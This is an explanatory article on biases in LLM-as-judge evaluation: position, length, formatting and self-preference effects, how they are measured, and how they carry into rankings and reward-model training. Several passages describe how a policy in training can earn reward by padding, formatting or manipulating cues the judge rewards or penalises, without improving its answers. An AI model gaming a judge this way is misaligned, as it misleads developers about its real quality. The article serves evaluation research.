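# Biases and exploitable shortcuts in LLM-as-judge evaluation

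## What is an LLM judge, and when is its preference a bias?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check the answer, as with summaries, essays or advice, and people would take too long to read thousands of outputs. They use the verdicts to rank systems on benchmarks and as the reward when training new models. Judges respond to features such as length, formatting and confident tone as well as to quality. A benchmark can therefore rank a wordy system above a better one, and a model in training can learn to write wordier answers instead of better ones.

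Earlier automatic metrics often counted the words an output shared with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended writing, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*. LLM judging became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The team collected about 3,000 votes on answers to them from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared the votes with the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 66%, against 63% to 67% among the humans. The often-quoted "over 80%" therefore applies only to pairs where both sides picked a winner.

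The common names for three biases come from the same paper. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the order, and verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Self-enhancement bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated their own answers higher than humans did, and GPT-3.5 did not, but there was too little data to establish whether the bias exists. These figures are historical, since all the judges date from 2023 or before.

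### From verdicts to rankings

In pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it receives one answer and gives it a number. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write its reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison detects small differences better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments, but its scores shift more when the judge model changes.

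Either form can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might not know the right one. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions in both answer orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, so the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. In rubric grading, the judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions, which can differ from one prompt to the next, and the score is the share of criteria met. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the method has spread from benchmarks into training, where the individual verdicts serve as rewards.

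The simplest summary of many comparisons is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. It depends on the opponents, since a mediocre system looks strong against weak ones. Leaderboards therefore often fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score *s* and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, the gap between them is about 0.69. The two gaps add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) adopted this model in *Chatbot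 Arena*, their paper on the public site where users vote between two anonymous systems. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains that the site counts each tie as both a win and a loss.

A judge's bias carries over into such scores. If A would win 65 of 100 comparisons with B under a fair judge, and a preference for long answers gives A ten more wins, the gap between their scores grows from 0.62 to 1.10. The fit does not show that the increase comes from length. Random mistakes are less harmful because they shrink the gaps but mostly preserve the order. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge averages out random mistakes, but it does not remove the bias and only narrows the error bars around the biased gap.

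### Judges as a training signal

A reward model does the same job as a prompted judge, but it is trained specifically to score answers. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Lambert (2025) derives the training rule in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare answers instead of systems. The formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred, and training adjusts the model to make the marked choices as probable as possible.

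In practice, a prompted judge's standard is written in its prompt, where anyone can read and change it, and the judge can write out its reasons. A reward model returns only a number, based on a standard stored in its weights. Both only approximate what the developers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors of reward models to habits that reliably won annotators' approval, such as an authoritative tone. A prompted judge has the blind spots of its underlying model. Developers often combine the two by training reward models on an LLM judge's verdicts.

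When developers train or select a model to score well with a judge, that model is called the policy. The mildest way to optimise the judge's score is best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model being trained. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, that model generates a group of answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. Scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 give adjusted rewards of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41,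 and so do scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.01 and 6.02. If four answers are equally good and the judge slightly favours the longest, that slight preference can therefore affect training as strongly as a large difference in scores would.

To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for the best policy under this rule, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by *e* raised to the power of the reward over β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, if an answer earns 0.2 extra points for its formatting, its probability relative to an equally good plain answer grows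 about 7.4 times. A larger β weakens both this effect and the learning of real quality. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows why it makes sense to limit optimisation against a learned judge. The experiment used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As policies were optimised against the small models, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in that score was fitted by *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *a* and *b* are constants and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The KL divergence is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about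 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and only about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In this setup, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the large model's score at a given KL divergence.

More preference data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. Both experiments measure a policy's total gain or loss in quality, but they don't identify the features it picked up during optimization. Identifying those features requires a definition of bias.

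### When a preference counts as a bias

Suppose an LLM judge compares answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil?" The short answer is "At 100 °C." One longer answer is "Water boils at 100 °C, meaning that once water reaches a temperature of 100 °C, it begins to boil," which only repeats the short answer. Another is "At 100 °C at sea level; at 2,000 metres, where the air pressure is lower, at about 93 °C," which adds useful information. The two longer answers are about the same length. If the judge picks each of them over the short answer, it appears to favour length equally in both comparisons, but only the first choice is a mistake.

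Whether a preference is a bias depends on the standard of quality. All three answers would be correct on a quiz whose answer key is "100 °C", so a preference for the one about altitude would be as unfounded as a preference for the repetitive one. But the one about altitude would be more useful to a cook in the mountains. The gold measure is the independent standard of quality used to check the judge, such as human labels or an answer key. A bias is a systematic preference for a feature that does not make the answer better by that standard. Length is a proxy, a measurable feature that the judge may reward in place of quality, and padding is a shortcut, a way to raise the score without improving the answer.

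*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) turns the boiling-water contrast into a test. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In 25 more, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to roughly 40% of its length. All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the cut one, which could reflect either good judgment or a crude preference for length. Only the expansion pairs distinguish the two explanations. In those pairs, three judges leaned towards the longer answer, one was close to neutral and one leaned towards the shorter. However, Soumik, not a panel of readers, decided that the expansions added nothing, and some readers do want a point elaborated. For formatting, Soumik asked two annotators, who preferred the version with headings and bullet points in 57% of 30 pairs, so a judge that did the same would only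 be matching them. The sample is tiny, but comparing judges with human readers is the right approach.

Other researchers include the gold measure in their definition of bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct, minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is correct. A judge with 90% accuracy in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 30 percentage points. A judge with equal accuracy in both cases has no length bias, no matter how often it picks the longer answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to self-preference. A strong model may favour its own answers because they are good, so the bias is how much more often it favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model.

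Human labels may themselves be biased. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures length bias as how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than human annotators do. GPT-4o-mini preferred it 11.3 points more often than the annotators, while Qwen2.5-7B preferred it 1.9 points less often. But when rating relevance in Hindi, the annotators themselves preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time, and a judge that did so equally often would have no bias by this measure. The longer Hindi answers may really have been more relevant, or people may be biased toward length too, in which case using their labels as the standard hides the same bias in judges. Comparing judgments with an answer key avoids this problem, but only for questions that have one.

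Sometimes the data cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with direct preferences, the longer output was also the better one by construction in 99.3% of cases. The researchers then had annotators judge the pairs again with the length difference reversed. But rewriting an answer to a target length can also change its content, and the paper concedes that its analysis cannot isolate length bias from substance.

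## Which biases do judges show, and how large are they?

Researchers separate a judge's response to one feature from its response to quality by building pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. To test for a formatting bias, for example, they write the same answer once with headings and bullet points and once as plain paragraphs. The content is the same, so an unbiased judge should call a tie or pick each version about equally often.

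### Pairs that differ in one feature

Soumik summarises the verdicts on such pairs in a signed bias score:

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers non-target})$$

The target is the version that the suspected bias would favour, such as the longer answer or the one formatted in markdown (simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text). The score is the share of comparisons the target wins minus the share it loses, so it runs from −1 to +1. If a judge picks the markdown version in 80 of 100 comparisons, picks the plain one in 10 and calls 10 ties, its score is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70. The score doesn't show how often a judge calls a tie, since +0.10 can come from 55 wins and 45 losses or from 10 wins and 90 ties.

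Soumik tested five judges on such pairs between April and June 2025, so all five are now old models. The last column of the table covers the 30 style pairs that Soumik's two annotators also judged.

| Judge | Style score | Verbosity score | Chose markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
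| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Human annotators | | | 57% |

Formatting was the largest bias for four of the five judges. (The paper says all five, but Llama scored slightly higher on verbosity than on style.) The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro far outside the human range and Llama only just outside it. The two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what would be expected by chance. People seem to have no shared preference here, unlike four of the judges.

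The preference for markdown also depends on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time for maths questions, but for creative writing their scores were +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read. Each of these scores is based on only 20 verdicts.

Each judge's verbosity score comes from 50 pairs. If a judge rarely calls a tie, chance alone can produce a score of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded answers, and Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could be noise.

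To measure position bias, Soumik showed each judge two identical answers, and no bias score exceeded 0.04. This test is easy because a judge can notice that the answers match and call a tie. Order matters more when the answers differ but are close in quality. When Soumik ran 400 real pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and counted a pair as a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%.

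### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges behave differently from older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026 alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In each pair of answers, one was known to be better, and the researchers added a cue, such as padding or an invented citation, to one of the two.

A judge may change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore sent every original prompt a second time and subtracted the number of verdicts that changed without a cue from the number that changed with one. The difference, which they call the excess, can understate a bias but not overstate it. Suppose a cue alone would flip 20 of 100 verdicts and chance alone would flip 10. Together, chance turns about 2 of the 20 back and flips about 8 of the other 80, which makes 26 changes.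 Subtracting 10 gives an excess of 16 rather than 20.

Swapping the order of the answers changed 1 to 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o family had looked almost free of position bias on Soumik's identical answers. For the other cues, the table shows how many percentage points more or less often each judge picked the answer with the cue.

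| Judge | Padding on better answer | Citation on better | Citation on worse | Emotional tone on better | Emotional tone on worse | Majority said to favour worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +6 | +12 | −16 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | −14 | −13 | −61 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −32 | −36 | −77 | −4 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −36 | −19 | −55 | −1 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −39 | −14 | −60 | −1 | +7 |
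| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −38 | −22 | −70 | −2 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −36 | −22 | −68 | −1 | +5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and invented citations, while every 2026 judge penalized both. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges have not become less biased overall since GPT-4o because stronger reactions to padding and citations have offset the near disappearance of position bias.

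Some of these reactions may be good judgment. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, so a judge could reasonably mark an answer down for including one. In the tone test, both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer. Rewriting it as an angry or fearful rant may have removed that advantage. The researchers did not have people judge the rewritten answers, so nobody knows how much of the effect is bias. They also did not test markdown, so their results do not update Soumik's style scores for these judges.

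The same experiment covered eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They showed more of the known biases than the ordinary LLM judges did. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 more of each model's 100 verdicts than chance would. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts, but two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone and swapped order also each moved the median model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. If developers use that probability as a reward, a policy could earn more reward by using a cue that never changes a verdict.

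### Twelve biases in eighteen judges

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models on the same material. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone, specific-sounding detail, claims of majority support, position, gender, race and a phrase that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first. They started with pairs of answers that people had already labelled. For style biases, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

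The strongest prompted judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2, all from 2025. Citations overturned 3% to 11% of their correct verdicts, confident wording 6% to 12%, emotional tone 3% to 8%, formatting 12% to 22%, and length 11% to 31%. The rates for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo were 28% for citations, 35% for confident wording and 22% for emotional tone. Prometheus 7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, had the highest rates for confident wording (68%) and emotional tone (51%).

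Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not predict these rates. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B each agreed with the human labels about 83% of the time before the changes, but afterwards one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

The low rates for emotional tone seem to contradict the results of Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges reacted to tone more than to anything else. Much of the difference probably arises because JudgeBiasBench adds the tone to the worse answer. A judge that penalizes emotional writing will then reject that answer more firmly and appear robust. In the table above, the 2026 judges likewise moved by 55 to 77 points when the tone was on the better answer, and by at most 4 when it was on the worse one. A test with the cue only on the worse answer can detect a reward for the cue but not a penalty. Both would affect training, since a policy can gain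 by adding what a judge rewards or by removing what it penalizes.

The bias sensitivity rate also counts verdicts that flip by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, with 384 verdicts going from correct to wrong. But 291 went from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points over the 4,504 pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from correct to wrong and 118 from wrong to correct, a loss of more than 21 points.

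The benchmark probably also errs in the other direction, by understating the biases of judges similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers discarded rewritten pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. This removed pairs in which the rewriting damaged the better answer, but also pairs in which the cue made Gemini choose the worse answer.

### What happens inside a biased judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. Seven judges first scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without added cues. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer, lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points, even with two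 types that tended to lower scores left out of the average. Llama 3.1 8B took off about half a point when a note said that most reviewers had liked the answer, but added about three quarters of a point when told that the author had carefully revised the text.

The team then studied the internal activations of three small open models. For each answer whose score had shifted strongly, they subtracted the activations for the plain version from those for the version with the cue. They combined these differences into a direction for each type of bias. Adding the direction to the activations while the model judged a plain answer changed the score as the cue would have. Subtracting it while the model judged an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its original level. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

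The biases apparently share a mechanism only partly. Using another bias's direction shifted the scores 2 to 2.5 times less than using the bias's own direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times more than using a random one.

The directions also helped predict when a judge would take points off for a cue. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, the predictions reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

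In the steering experiments, changing activations along these directions is enough to produce or remove a biased score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that a judge normally arrives at its biased scores this way. The directions also come from cases where the score moved strongly, and small, common shifts might look different.

### Where a preference for length comes from

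One likely source of length bias is the preference data. If annotators prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will score long answers higher. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula then scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The labels don't show which part of the score reflects taste and which reflects quality. A model trained on the choices of the Hindi annotators in PRIMEAPE, who picked the longer answer far more than 60% of the time, would learn a much larger gap.

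A preference for length can also arise from unbiased labels, because complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, as in Soumik's pairs of complete and cut answers.

Some arithmetic shows why an accurate judge would use this information. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge's reading of the content identifies the better answer 65% of the time. Now its reading favours the shorter answer. The chance that the longer one is better anyway is

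$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.35}{0.70 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.65} \approx 0.56$$

so the judge does best to ignore its own reading and pick the longer answer. If its reading were right 80% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.37, and it should pick the shorter one. A judge trained to agree with labels as often as possible will therefore rely on length most where it understands the content least. The rule works only while length and quality go together. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, length no longer indicates quality, but the judge still treats it as if it did.

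Length is also very easy for a model to detect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of how verbose answers were and found that LLM judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, while human ratings had a correlation of 0.44. These ratings measured verbosity, not quality, so they do not show whether judges prefer longer answers, but they suggest that judges equate verbosity with word count more than people do.

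If preference data contributes to these biases, better data should reduce them. Zhou and colleagues tested two generations of the Skywork reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model lost 15.5% of its correct verdicts to length and 20.4% to formatting, compared with 22.2% and 46.8% for the older one. They attribute the improvement to larger and cleaner preference datasets, but no experiment has separated the effect of the data from the other differences between the models. Lukassen and colleagues could not determine why the 2026 judges now penalise padding, because the judges' developers have not published the training data.

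### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is harder to measure than a preference for length, because nobody can change who wrote an answer and keep everything else the same. A common method is to use only questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, so that any vote for its own answer is a mistake. But these questions are also difficult for the judge, and if it could not solve a problem, it may not be able to identify the right solution either. A judge that picks at random will choose its own wrong answer half the time, even if it has no self-preference.

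*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* introduced a control for this. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a correct reference answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to a vote for itself. They then replace its answer with a wrong answer to the same question by another model and repeat the comparison. The question is just as hard and the right verdict is the same, but the judge's own answer is no longer involved. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

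$$\Delta = P(\text{own wrong answer beats reference}) - P(\text{other model's wrong answer beats reference})$$

On competition maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a 34% chance, leaving 20 points of self-preference. Llama 3.1 70B showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers a 28% chance and other models' wrong answers a 30% chance.

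Across 16 models, 9 datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the control, and half of the individual results lost statistical significance. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even scored their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than those of other models.

The remaining self-preference is concentrated in certain tasks and models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 judges still favoured their own answers significantly, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23 points. Smaller effects remained for translation, instruction following and questions about common misconceptions. The larger Qwen2.5 models favoured their own answers across several tasks.

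A judge that believes its own mistake will naturally prefer an answer that repeats it over one that is wrong in a different way. A check using only replacement answers with the same mistake gave similar but less precise results. Other weaknesses remain. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on 20 questions, and on open-ended tasks other language models decided which answer was better. If some replacement answers came from models in the judge's own family, the control would also cancel out any preference for that family's shared style.

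*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave others' answers. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps don't account for differences in quality, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears with controls.

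*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. This does not prove favouritism, since a model presumably applies the same standards when it writes an answer as when it judges one. The size of the effect depended heavily on the measure. Terra, one of the two GPT judges, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. But by another measure, which compares the points each judge gives to the same answer, Terra had the panel's strongest bias against itself, at −0.75 points. A strict judge gives fewer points to every answer, including its own, so comparing raw points mixes strictness with self-preference.

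### Measurement errors that look like bias

Strictness distorts comparisons between systems as well. If a lenient judge grades one system and a strict judge another, the first may look better for no other reason. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model that estimates strictness separately, the many-facet Rasch model. It sets the probability that a system receives score *k* as

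$$P(\text{score} = k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k} (\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_m)\right)$$

where *θ* is the system's ability, *δ* the difficulty of the question, *α* the judge's strictness and *τₘ* the threshold for reaching score *m*. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so going from 8 to 9 can take a larger improvement than going from 5 to 6. Simply averaging the scores treats the steps as equal, which can reverse an estimated effect, and collecting more data does not correct the error.

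Confusing an answer's length with its place in the prompt can also reverse a result. Soumik's first analysis assumed that the expanded answer always came first, but some expansions were shorter than the originals, and the longer text came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. By that method, a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 34/50 − 16/50 = +0.36 instead of +1. The first analysis concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers. After Soumik matched each verdict to the text that was actually longer, three of the five leaned towards longer answers. The style pairs had a similar flaw because the markdown version always came first, until Soumik added a copy of each pair in the reverse order.

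Some apparent biases are reactions to any change, whatever its content. In JudgeBiasBench, adding a sentence that stated the author's gender overturned 15% to 35% of reward models' correct verdicts, but the benchmark has no neutral sentence for comparison. Lukassen and colleagues included one, a note that the assistant was a software engineer. For their 2026 judges, neither this note nor the notes about gender, race or religion changed more than 2 of 100 verdicts beyond chance. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this does not show that the reward models are free of gender bias. But without a neutral sentence, it is hard to tell whether they reacted to the stated gender or to the addition of a sentence.

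When judges give scores, the limits of the scale can also distort how large a bias appears. An answer scored 9 out of 10 can gain one point but lose eight, so praise will appear to have less effect than criticism even if the judge reacts equally strongly to both. This could have explained Xu and colleagues' finding that unfavourable cues matter more than favourable ones. They checked by asking the judges to grade more strictly, which lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5 and left room in both directions. Unfavourable cues still had the larger effect.

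*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which examines how earlier scores influence a judge, made a similar check on a scale that ends at 5. Scores near the top tended to fall further, but away from the top, 50 of 60 effects were still negative, with an average drop of 0.23 points. The limit of the scale therefore could not explain all the drops.

Another remedy is to divide each change in score by the largest change possible in that direction. In *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), a benchmark for judges of text and images, a drop from 9 to 7 counts as 2/8, or 0.25, because the score could have fallen by 8 points. A drop from 3 to 1 counts as 2/2, or 1. When measuring drops, the benchmark leaves out answers that already have the lowest score, since their scores cannot fall.

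Many judges do not use the whole scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a tendency to avoid extreme scores, which is especially harmful in clinical screening, where extreme cases matter most. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will also appear free of other biases. Of the ten judges that scored their own and others' answers, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, so Llama 4 Maverick's self-preference gap of only 0.04 points is weak evidence that it is fair.

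## Can length and style be subtracted from the scores?

If a judge favours long answers, an evaluator can correct its scores afterwards. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per character. But judges score on different scales, so a penalty that suits one may have no effect on another and make a third prefer short answers. More careful methods estimate the size of the preference from the judge's own scores or verdicts and subtract that. These methods all assume something about how length and quality are related.

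### Equal lengths in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. In 2024, the baseline model's win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

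Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction *x* from three parts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\mathrm{sd}(L_m - L_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

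Here *m* is the tested model, *b* is the baseline, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The *θ* terms stand for the overall quality of the two models. *γ* is the difficulty of the instruction, and the *ψ* terms let difficulty affect some models more than others.

The middle part covers length. It divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by the standard deviation of that difference, then applies the tanh function, which levels off as the difference grows. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76, and an answer three standard deviations longer counts as 0.995. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length part to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

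Suppose the quality and difficulty parts add up to −0.5 and *φ* is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the regression predicts σ(−0.5 + 0.76), a 56.5% chance of winning. Without the length part, the chance is σ(−0.5), or 37.8%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% (concise) to 51.6% (detailed). Models that wrote short answers moved up the ranking, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that gained 20 places. Several open models tuned with a reward model lost eight places each, which fits the suspicion that they had benefited from the judge's length bias.

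After the length correction, the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, an increase that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). At most, this shows that the corrected judge agrees better with Arena's voters. Those voters also favour longer answers, so better agreement does not show that the length bias is gone.

The regression gives each model one quality value, adjusted for the difficulty of the instruction. If a model wins more often on questions where it writes more than usual, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But a model may write more on the questions it can answer better. Attributing the wins to length is reasonable when length depends on a style request, as in the test with concise and detailed answers, but less so when it depends on how much there is to say.

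The correction also created a new shortcut. If a model's bad answers are all very short, the regression can attribute their losses to length and predict that the model would have won at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tested this with altered GPT-4 answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of *φ* reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

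### Style control in the Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar correction to the votes of people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

The *β* values are the models' scores. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers' values for one feature, divided by their sum and then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The *γ* values measure how much each feature affects the votes.

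| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

An increase of one unit in the normalised length feature multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^0.249, or 1.28, which turns an even match into a 56% chance. The markdown features matter much less once length is in the regression. Without length, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's coefficient therefore includes the effect of any omitted feature correlated with it.

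The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the correction may also remove some credit for real quality, since a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

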